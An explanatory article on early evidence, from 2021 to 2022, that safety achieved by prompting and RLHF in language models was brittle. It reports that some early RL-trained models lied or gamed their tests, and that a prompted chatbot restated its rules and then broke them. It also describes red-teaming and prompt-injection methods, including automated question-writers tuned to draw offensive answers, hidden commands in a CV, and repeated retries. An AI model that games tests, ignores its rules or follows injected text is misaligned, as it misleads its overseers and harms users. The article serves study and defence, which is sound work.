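# Early evidence that instruction-following safety in language models was brittle, 2021 to 2022

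## How developers hoped to control language models by instruction

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In 2021 and 2022 the companies building the largest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were turning them into assistants for the public and needed to stop them from producing insults, falsehoods and help with crimes. Most of their safety measures worked through ordinary language. Developers wrote instructions, showed the models examples of good replies, paid people to judge the results, and searched for inputs that led to bad output so that they could train against them. Each measure made harmful output rarer, but none eliminated it, and people who looked for failures kept finding them. They found failures in ChatGPT within a day of its release in November 2022. Researchers have argued ever since about whether these failures were the ordinary defects of a new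 technology or a sign that safety training had changed only the surface of the models' behaviour.

### Predicting text and following instructions

Training starts from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it minimises

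$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. To write something, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with this training and nothing further is a base model. OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion weights, is the base model from which the company's early safety work started.

The prediction objective makes no reference to a user. If someone types a question, a base model produces whatever would plausibly follow it in a document, which may be an answer, more questions (as on an exam sheet), or abuse (as in a comment thread). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page and helping a user safely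 are different tasks. They added that making a model bigger does not by itself correct the misalignment.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and filters

The easiest way to close this gap is with a prompt, text that the developer places before the user's input. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. If a base model gives a reply $X$ the probability $P(X)$, then after a prompt $C$ the probability is $P(X \mid C)$, and the developer tries to find a $C$ that makes good replies likely. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, so that the most likely continuation was another reply of the same kind. They expected the method to have significant limits. A prompted model imitates something in its training text, and it can reproduce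 the manner of an honest assistant while falsely implying, for example, that it can book a flight. The model also receives the developer's words and the user's words as one text, and a base model has no rule that gives either of them authority over the other.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the replies they want the model to give, and the model trains on them by the same next-token procedure used in pretraining. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and built a set of roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers.

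Demonstrations are slow to write, and they show a model what to do without showing it what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations was the first of three steps. The second was to fit a reward model, which is another language model altered to output a single score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. The researchers then trained the reward model to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher score, by minimising

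$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the reply the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other reply, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two scores differ by 2, the predicted probability that a contractor would choose the higher-scoring reply is about 88%.

In the last step the fine-tuned model writes replies to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights towards replies with high scores. No person has to judge these replies. The quantity to maximise is, on average over the prompts,

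$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model after the demonstrations and $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training. (The final InstructGPT models also rehearsed ordinary text prediction, so as not to lose other skills.) The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the demonstration-trained model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model pushed hard enough against an approximation will find replies that score well without being good. The approximation was a rough one. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was not much more to extract.

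If the demonstrations and comparisons favour declining harmful requests, the same method trains the model to refuse them. What the model learns to refuse depends on which requests people thought to include.

A safeguard classifier screens a language model's output without changing the model. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a simple one in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a paper from the research group Redwood Research. A generator proposes a sentence, the classifier scores how likely it is to break the rule, and the system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold and generates another. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a preference model of the kind used in RLHF can also serve as a filter. Both kinds of filter learn from examples and can misjudge text that does not resemble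 them.

### The optimistic argument

Controlling language models by instruction looked promising compared with what people had feared earlier. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that a few years before, the likely route to artificial general intelligence had seemed to be training agents from scratch by reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds. Such agents would have maximised simple scores, like survival or winning, and would have known little about human values, so aligning them would have been a lot of work.

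In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu argued that language models come "preloaded" with knowledge of human values from reading the internet, and that out of the box they are not independent agents with goals of their own. If that is right, developers can refer to human values in words and rely on the model to know what the words mean, instead of writing the values down as a formula. Bayesian Investor's *Review of AI alignment progress* (2023) summarized the hope as telling AIs to do what humans want, having them understand that, and having them obey.

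The early results were encouraging. People preferred InstructGPT's output to that of a base model a hundred times larger, and fine-tuning it took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that InstructGPT did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, that the company was underinvesting in robustness, and that RLHF would probably not be enough for general AI. Its more modest aim was a model aligned well enough to help with alignment research.

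The argument's contrast between language models and the old game-playing systems is less sharp now, because developers have since trained language models with far more reinforcement learning and used them as agents. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike noted that several of the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had lied or gamed their tests. Leike judged that fairly simple interventions then reduced this behaviour during 2025. The post is more optimistic than the one from 2022, though Leike considers aligning systems much smarter than people an open problem.

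The hope had another problem from the start, which was that "understand and obey" combines three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. A company might, for example, instruct a model never to reveal a customer's address.

- The model understands the instruction. To check, ask it to explain the rule, or to pick out replies that break it.
- The model usually follows the instruction. To check, read a sample of ordinary conversations.
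- The model follows the instruction when someone is trying to prevent that. The sample of ordinary conversations probably contains no such attempt, so somebody has to go and make one.

The knowledge a language model absorbs from the internet is evidence that it can understand instructions, but much weaker evidence that it will obey them, because a program that predicts text can use its understanding of a rule to write a convincing character who breaks it. Understanding can even help an attacker, because an elaborate cover story only works on a system that can follow it. Good scores from human raters are evidence of how a model usually behaves. The difference between usual behaviour and behaviour under attack still mattered in early 2026, when Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reported that models were following their specifications better as they grew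 more capable, but listed robustness against adversaries among the problems not yet fully solved.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Average-case reliability is how well a system behaves on typical inputs, while worst-case reliability is how well it behaves on the inputs most likely to make it fail. Ziegler and colleagues made nearly the same distinction between average-case performance and what they called high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use.

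RLHF maximises average reward over training prompts. A kind of request that appears once in a million prompts barely affects that average, and a kind that never appears does not affect it at all. For many purposes this is fine. Paul Christiano argued in *Low-stakes alignment* that when no single decision matters much, good average performance is enough, because developers can keep collecting the system's mistakes and retraining on them before anything irreversible happens. Retraining comes too late when a single mistake could cause irreversible harm.

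Suppose that after safety training a model still breaks its rules in 1 conversation out of 10,000. At this residual failure rate, ten million conversations would produce about 1,000 failures. That is tolerable if the model is merely rude, but not if it gives someone a usable recipe for a nerve agent. The developer may also have had no warning, because a test of 1,000 conversations has roughly a 90% chance of finding no failures. Safety test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

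A single user who wants the same system to fail can retry as often as they like. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$. This is about 10% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. A short script can easily make that many attempts, which would be tedious by hand.

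Most attackers can do better than blind repetition, because an average failure rate doesn't show how the failures are spread. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every request carries the same tiny risk, or that the model handles 9,999 requests perfectly and always fails on the remaining one. In the second case, a user only has to find the bad request once, and it will then work every time for anyone who copies it.

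Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Jones and colleagues measured this by sampling many replies to the same query and counting how often the forbidden behaviour appeared. Many queries had a low but non-zero rate, including jailbreaks that had seemed to fail when tried once. If query $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad output across all queries is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, and the few most dangerous queries often account for much of it. The researchers could extrapolate those extremes from small tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. That result covers queries drawn from one fixed source, so it does not bound what a person will find by studying each refusal and adjusting the next attempt.

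Because very low failure rates are hard to measure directly, Ziegler and colleagues proposed two proxies for worst-case reliability: the failure rate on inputs that people designed to cause failures, and the effort it takes to find a new input that causes one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks on language models can override either the developer's training or the instructions of an application built on the model. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection targets an application that combines its own instructions with text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page. The model follows something in that text instead of the application's instructions. The user may be the victim and may never see the words that caused the attack.

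Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. He thought confusing it with jailbreaking did practical harm, because a company might buy a jailbreak filter and assume that its email assistant was safe. But a request to forward sales figures contains nothing such a filter would look for. It is harmful only because it came from a stranger's email and not from the assistant's owner.

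In a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gave the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat it as a command. Programmers fixed SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by having the database software keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token.

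Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Some of a chatbot's safety rules may come from training and others from a prompt written by the service's operator. According to Willison, a user who gets the model to ignore the rules in the prompt has jailbroken it by prompt injection.

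## 2021 to early 2022: safety by prompt, and the first large automated test of it

In 2021 a prompt was the easiest way to make a language model behave well, and early tests suggested that prompts worked better as models grew. Much of the evidence came in December, when Askell and colleagues prompted models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters using 14 invented conversations. Two of the researchers had written the conversations informally, before the team had any tests to score them on. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never refuses a request or resists manipulation, so a prompted model that declined to help with something harmful could not have been copying an example.

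### What the fourteen conversations achieved

The researchers wrote about 200 test items, roughly 50 each on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and 50 on other behaviour. Each item paired a query $q$ with a better and a worse reply. To find out which reply $a$ a model favoured, they computed

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much more likely the query makes the reply. (Raw probabilities are hard to compare when one reply is much longer than the other.) Larger models chose the better reply more often even without the prompt. The prompt raised the scores and made them climb faster with size, including on harmlessness, where it had offered no demonstration. Askell and colleagues found this mildly encouraging but unsurprising, since larger models were already known to be better at picking up the implied setting of a text.

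However, choosing between two finished replies is easier than writing a good one. The models did best on the honesty items, which the researchers found a bit ironic because the same models made things up in open-ended conversation.

A second experiment examined what the models wrote. The team took 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts. Each model completed every opening 25 times, and an automatic detector scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. Without the prompt, average toxicity rose with model size. The prompt lowered the average, and on the toxic openings the reduction was greater for larger models. Most completions from the largest model scored near zero, while a smaller group scored high. The prompt lowered that model's average by making toxic completions less frequent rather than milder.

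Two details make the result weaker than it looks. The prompted models, unlike the plain ones, were also asked to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the conversations and the request. And when the researchers took the worst of each 25 completions instead of the average, the prompt helped only the larger models on toxic openings and made the smaller ones worse.

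The prompt did little harm to the models' abilities. On two sets of Python programming problems, it hurt the small models' performance but slightly helped the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered accuracy for models of every size.

Askell and colleagues thought prompting might go further than they had first expected, but called its effect "modest when measured against the overall goal of alignment". They saw the prompt as a baseline for better methods and planned to test a system against adversaries once a baseline had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2022 and found prompted models no harder to attack than plain ones.

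### Moving a prompt into the weights

Long prompts are awkward to use. Anthropic's models could process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the 14 conversations left room for only about 1,500 tokens of anything else. Askell and colleagues got round this with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

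Here $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $X$ is text from a large general collection. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. At each position $t$ in the text it equals

$$\sum_v p_0(v \mid C, x_{<t}) \log \frac{p_0(v \mid C, x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

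where $v$ runs over every token that could come next and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far.

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if it had just read the prompt, which differs from fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list instead makes the model more likely to produce similar lists, but doesn't train it to begin a new document with 64.

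The 52-billion-parameter model read the prompt followed by a sample of text, and the researchers stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at every position. They trained models of all sizes to reproduce those probabilities without seeing the prompt. Half the samples were general pretraining text and half were questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. These distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, though human raters preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time.

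Distillation saves space, but it cannot make a model safer than the prompted model it imitates. Like RLHF, it also optimises an average. Here the average is over ordinary web text, so hostile conversations have little effect on it.

### Eighty questions and answers

Six months before Anthropic's paper, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI obtained similar gains by fine-tuning GPT-3 on very little data. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they picked eight sensitive topics, including terrorism, health and relationships, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. A reply about beauty, for example, should oppose unhealthy standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them in line with these positions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects like history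 and technology, and the other ten targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, up to 175 billion weights, on these 80 answers. They fine-tuned a control group on passages from books and Wikipedia to test whether good prose alone was enough. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 answers beat both the control group and the models that were not fine-tuned, by the widest margin at the largest size. Fine-tuning on the book and Wikipedia passages reduced toxicity somewhat, but much less than the 80 answers did. On most tests of ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

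The training set had nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the model was generalising. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on text in GPT-3's pretraining data that already showed the desired behaviour. Because that data was so broad, they thought the same method could in theory make the model support nearly any position. If that is right, someone else who could fine-tune the model could probably reverse the change just as easily.

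They partly acknowledged the limits of their test. It used only English questions in a question-and-answer format, plus some open-ended sentences about gender, religion and race. Each model wrote three replies to each of 40 questions, or 120 in all, too few to reveal rare failures. The questions covered difficult topics, but nobody adjusted them to get around the training. Even after fine-tuning, smaller models still completed a sentence about Muslims with words related to terrorism.

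Solaiman and Dennison described the method as relatively cheap, but *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflicts in GPT-3, said it took a lot of labour, time and money. It also stressed that the result depends on the values of the engineers, writers and raters.

### Attacks on chatbots

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) at Facebook AI Research paid crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with chatbots and goad them into saying something unsafe. About 40% of all the messages in the resulting 5,784 conversations were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

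With practice, the workers got better at drawing unsafe replies from the bots, both within a conversation and from one to the next. After the researchers told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity, the bots gave more unsafe replies, although the workers' own messages had become less offensive. A filter that looked for bad language in the user's messages would have caught fewer of these attacks.

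The researchers set aside 180 of the conversations as a fixed test, had each system write the next reply, and asked people to judge whether it was safe. Facebook's BlenderBot replied safely 55% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-2 59.4%. The team then tried two defences. The first was a safeguard classifier, trained partly on the adversarial conversations, that changed the subject whenever it flagged a message. This raised BlenderBot's rate of safe replies to 94.4%. For the second, the researchers trained the chatbot on data in which they had replaced the reply with a change of subject wherever a classifier flagged an exchange. That chatbot replied safely 78.3% of the time.

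The ranking reversed on a second test, which used 180 ordinary toxic comments from Wikipedia instead of deliberate attacks. The systems with classifiers scored about 98%, and the chatbot with safety trained into it scored higher, so this test alone would not have shown that the chatbot did worse under attack.

Even the better defence gave ten bad replies in 180, and Xu and colleagues asked whether a 5.6% failure rate under attack was good enough to release a system. The real rate could be higher, because the test replayed conversations that workers had held with various bots, so no attacker could see the defended system's replies and try again. The team had also pointed out in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, that a chatbot can be too cautious, since one that dodges every question is inoffensive but useless as a conversation partner.

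Lower toxicity scores could also be misleading. Askell and colleagues warned that human raters often disagree about what is toxic and that their labels can be biased against some minorities. They cited *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021), among others. Solaiman and Dennison reported other researchers' finding that detoxification methods can lead systems to flag the names of social groups as harmful. A model trained against such a detector could improve its score by avoiding any mention of those groups.

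### Half a million questions for Gopher

In December 2021 the AI company DeepMind described Gopher, a base model with 280 billion weights. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported that larger models in the Gopher family were better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to continue a toxic prompt with more toxicity.

DeepMind turned Gopher into a chatbot with a prompt. The prompt describes a knowledgeable assistant that is "respectful, polite and inclusive" and always tells the truth, and gives a sample conversation. Unlike Anthropic's prompt, it shows the assistant declining requests. Asked to compare two presidents, the assistant replies that it was trained not to have political opinions, and asked about a tingling leg, it recommends a doctor. The model had received no such training, since the chatbot was only the base model given this prompt.

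In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this chatbot on a scale that human attackers could not match. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* describes their three-step method.

1. A language model writes a question.
2. The chatbot answers it.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive, and counts it as a failure if the probability is at least 50%.

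Gopher also generated the questions, but without the assistant prompt. In the simplest version, it continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher that the team fine-tuned on the conversations from Xu and colleagues.

The question-writing model produced half a million different questions, most of them small talk about jobs, family and hobbies. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. It flagged only 2.3% of the questions, and more than four fifths of the flagged answers followed harmless questions. The flagged answers included insults to the user, sexual remarks and a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data.

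Perez and colleagues then looked for harder questions. They showed the question-writer examples that had already worked, fine-tuned it on such examples, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

$$-\log\big(1 - r(x,y)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when the classifier is undecided and 4.6 when it is 99% sure. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the question-writer close to where it had started, and the team tried three strengths.

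| Source of the questions | Offensive answers | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| List with successful examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful examples | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
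| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Human attackers hired by Xu and colleagues | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often gave a bad answer when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the question-writing model kept generating variations of that question.

### Two failure rates for one chatbot

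The chatbot was the same in every row of the table. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that it answers question $x$ offensively, and $p(x)$ the share of the questions that are $x$. The measured failure rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

The chatbot determines $h$ and the question-writer determines $p$. Reinforcement learning changed only $p$, by moving it towards questions where $h$ was already high.

The effect can be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chatbot fails on 40% of questions about being invisible and similar fantasies, and on 3% of all other questions. If 2% of ordinary questions are about such fantasies, the overall failure rate is $0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.03$, or about 3.7%, but someone who asks only about fantasies sees a failure rate of 40%.

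The 3.7% figure estimates the failure rate for users who ask ordinary questions, to the extent that the generated questions resemble theirs. The 42.3% figure is closer to what a user would see after discovering a weakness, but it is an average, so some of the questions behind it must have led to failures at least that often. A different search might also have found worse questions. Both figures count every failure equally, whether it is an answer about using invisibility to spy on people or a vicious insult, so 42.3% does not mean that two answers in five were seriously harmful.

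### What classifier error does to the figures

All these rates depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. If the true share of offensive answers is $\pi$, and the classifier catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the measured rate $m$ is

$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If the classifier caught 80% of offensive answers and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, the true rates would be about 2.2% where the team measured 3.7%, and about 52% where it measured 42.3%. False alarms distort the measured rate most when offensive answers are rare, because there are more harmless answers to misjudge, while missed failures matter more when offensive answers are common.

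Those error rates are only an illustration. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time on the adversarial conversations from Xu and colleagues. It must have done better on harmless answers to plain questions, since wrongly flagging 15% of them would have produced a measured rate far above 3.7%. It could also respond to speaking order as well as content. The human attackers in its training data always spoke first, so it had become more likely to flag the first speaker's messages, and it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as answers until the team found a correction.

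The 42.3% figure from reinforcement learning may also be too high. The question-writing model's reward depended on the classifier's score, so an answer wrongly flagged as offensive raised the reward as much as one that was offensive. False alarms may therefore be more common among the model's questions than among plain ones. Perez and colleagues advised having people or other classifiers check flagged answers when a classifier produces many false alarms. They considered missed failures a worse problem, because nobody reviews them.

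Classifier error makes the exact rates uncertain, but not the existence of the failures. The paper includes many of the answers, and plenty are plainly insulting or threatening.

### Failures that a single score does not capture

In a few of the printed answers, the chatbot restated the prompt's rule and then broke it. In one, it acknowledged a request to avoid political, social and religious issues, said it was ignoring the request, and talked about sex. In another, it mentioned that it was supposed to avoid such opinions and then criticised Elon Musk's ethics. The rule had clearly affected the text, since the answers restated it, but restating a rule and then breaking it is also a plausible way for a conversation to continue. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often this happened.

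When Perez and colleagues asked the chatbot the same questions about hundreds of groups of people, it tended to speak well of some religious minorities and badly of white men. They suspected that the prompt's emphasis on inclusiveness caused this, and suggested adding an example to the prompt that treats a majority group and a minority group with equal respect.

Other tests looked for private information. When the questions asked for a phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained one. Some of the numbers belonged to real people or to suicide helplines, and the chatbot sometimes gave them out as its own. In 1,709 answers to the original half-million questions, it repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. A classifier for offensive language would have missed most of this, so the team needed separate checks.

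The team had Gopher play a provocative user for up to 16 turns, and offensive replies became more common as these conversations went on. The more offensive replies the chatbot had already given, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. This fits how prompting works, because each new reply depends on the whole text so far. After a few bad exchanges, that text includes recent examples of the assistant being rude as well as the older examples of it being polite.

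Perez and colleagues hoped that developers could use such tests to fix problems before release, by removing bad training data, blocking phrases, adding examples to the prompt or training the model against its failures. Developers can test before outsiders do, ask as many questions as they like and inspect the training data. But an outsider needs only one attack that works, and attacks on one model often work on another. Finding failures also did not require a model as large as Gopher, because a question-writing model one-fortieth of its size drew offensive answers 4.3% of the time with a plain list of questions, slightly more often than Gopher had.

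## March 2022: InstructGPT followed harmful instructions too

DeepMind's chatbot relied on a prompt alone, whereas OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with RLHF. OpenAI made these models the default for its customers in January 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues published the full results in March. The training made the models much better at following instructions, including instructions to produce toxic text.

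### What the training improved

The main test used prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to the largest GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. On tasks like summarising, where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some customers found the new models less creative.

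The training also carried over to kinds of requests that were rare in the training data. About 96% of the data was in English, but when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French. GPT-3 wrote more story assignments instead of a story. When the researchers asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. It could also answer questions about computer code, though not always correctly. The researchers picked these prompts by hand and did not measure how often the behaviour carried over.

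InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few questions with false premises, and thought deliberately collecting difficult examples could greatly reduce the problem.

### Toxicity under three instructions

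Unlike Askell and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues tested every model with and without a request for inoffensive text. Each model completed the same sentence openings with no instruction, when told to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and when told to be as biased and offensive as possible.

The openings came from RealToxicityPrompts, the same public collection that Anthropic had used. Its creators took about 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each of four toxicity ranges, and split each into an opening and a continuation, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). OpenAI's team drew 5,000 openings spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic. That sample had a larger share of toxic openings than usual, so the scores are higher than in a standard test.

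Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. It was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its developers calibrated it so that a score can be read as the probability that a text is toxic, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). The average scores for the largest models were as follows.

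| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| RLHF without rehearsing text prediction | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and its average toxicity score was about 16% lower. This advantage disappeared when there was no instruction. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 and wrote very toxic text even when the opening text was fairly harmless.

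The effect of the offensive instruction did not rise steadily with model size. The InstructGPT model with 6 billion weights averaged 0.512, higher than the largest model. The smallest averaged 0.263, barely above the 0.250 for a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### How reliable the toxicity scores are

Contractors rated how three of the largest models completed 1,729 openings, and their ratings agreed with the scorer's. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and about the same with no instruction. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but the contractors judged that its completions fitted their openings worst, and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be writing very short or degenerate text, which would make its low toxicity less impressive.

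These human ratings did not cover the instruction to be offensive, so that result depends on the automatic scorer. The scorer has known biases, but it rated every model, and a rise from 0.285 to 0.400 is hard to attribute to scoring error alone. The difference between 0.231 and 0.234 is probably too small to be meaningful.

The experiment also measured only typical behaviour, because each model wrote one completion per opening, choosing the most probable token at every step. Taking the worst of 25 completions, as Anthropic had done, would have shown worst-case reliability better. The experiment can't be repeated with the original scorer after 31 December 2026, when the service closes, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

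### No clear improvement on bias

For bias, the researchers used two public collections of paired sentences. In one pair, a mechanic calls to say that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. In another, the hard worker is called Carl or Jerome. The researchers computed how strongly a model favoured one sentence of each pair, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the model's probability for sentence $i$, scaled so that the two add up to 1. An even split gives 1 bit, which counts as unbiased, and an 80–20 split gives about 0.72.

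With no instruction, InstructGPT scored almost the same as GPT-3, with 0.737 against 0.735 on the first collection and 0.413 against 0.410 on the second. An instruction to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.696 and 0.243, which means it became more biased by this measure.

That drop is hard to interpret because the instruction to be offensive also lowered the scores, to 0.690 and 0.205. Entropy measures how certain a model is, whichever sentence it favours, so a model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would count as heavily biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought instructions made the model more certain whether or not its choices followed stereotypes. The test therefore gives no evidence that the training reduced bias, and only weak evidence that asking for respect increased it.

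### Why obedience is not the same as harmlessness

InstructGPT responded more strongly to the instructions than GPT-3 did. GPT-3's average toxicity score differed by 0.052 between the respectful and offensive instructions, and InstructGPT's by 0.204, about four times as much. The difference was 0.057 for the model trained only on demonstrations, so most of the change seems to have come from the reinforcement learning. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without continued training on ordinary text prediction had a difference of 0.222, so the text prediction was not the cause.

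This probably happened because the reward model gave higher scores to replies that did what the prompt asked, and much of this effect carried over to harmful requests. When there was no instruction, the opening text was the only sign of what the user wanted, and a natural continuation of a toxic sentence is often toxic. The safety of the output therefore depended largely on who wrote the prompt.

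Training a model to follow instructions can also make it more useful to someone with bad intentions. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which someone asks how to shoplift without being caught. GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions, some of them about crimes. The reply was unhelpful because GPT-3 had not treated the question as a request for an answer, not because it had refused. InstructGPT answered the question with general tips.

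Whether the training lowers toxicity overall depends on what people ask for. Suppose a share $q$ of prompts ask for offensive text and the rest ask for respectful text. Using the scores above, InstructGPT's average toxicity minus GPT-3's is

$$(1-q)(0.196-0.233) + q(0.400-0.285) = -0.037 + 0.152q$$

The training makes InstructGPT less toxic overall as long as fewer than about 24% of prompts ask for offensive text. A company testing the model on ordinary customers would probably see an improvement, but for a user who only asks for offensive text, the training has made the model more toxic.

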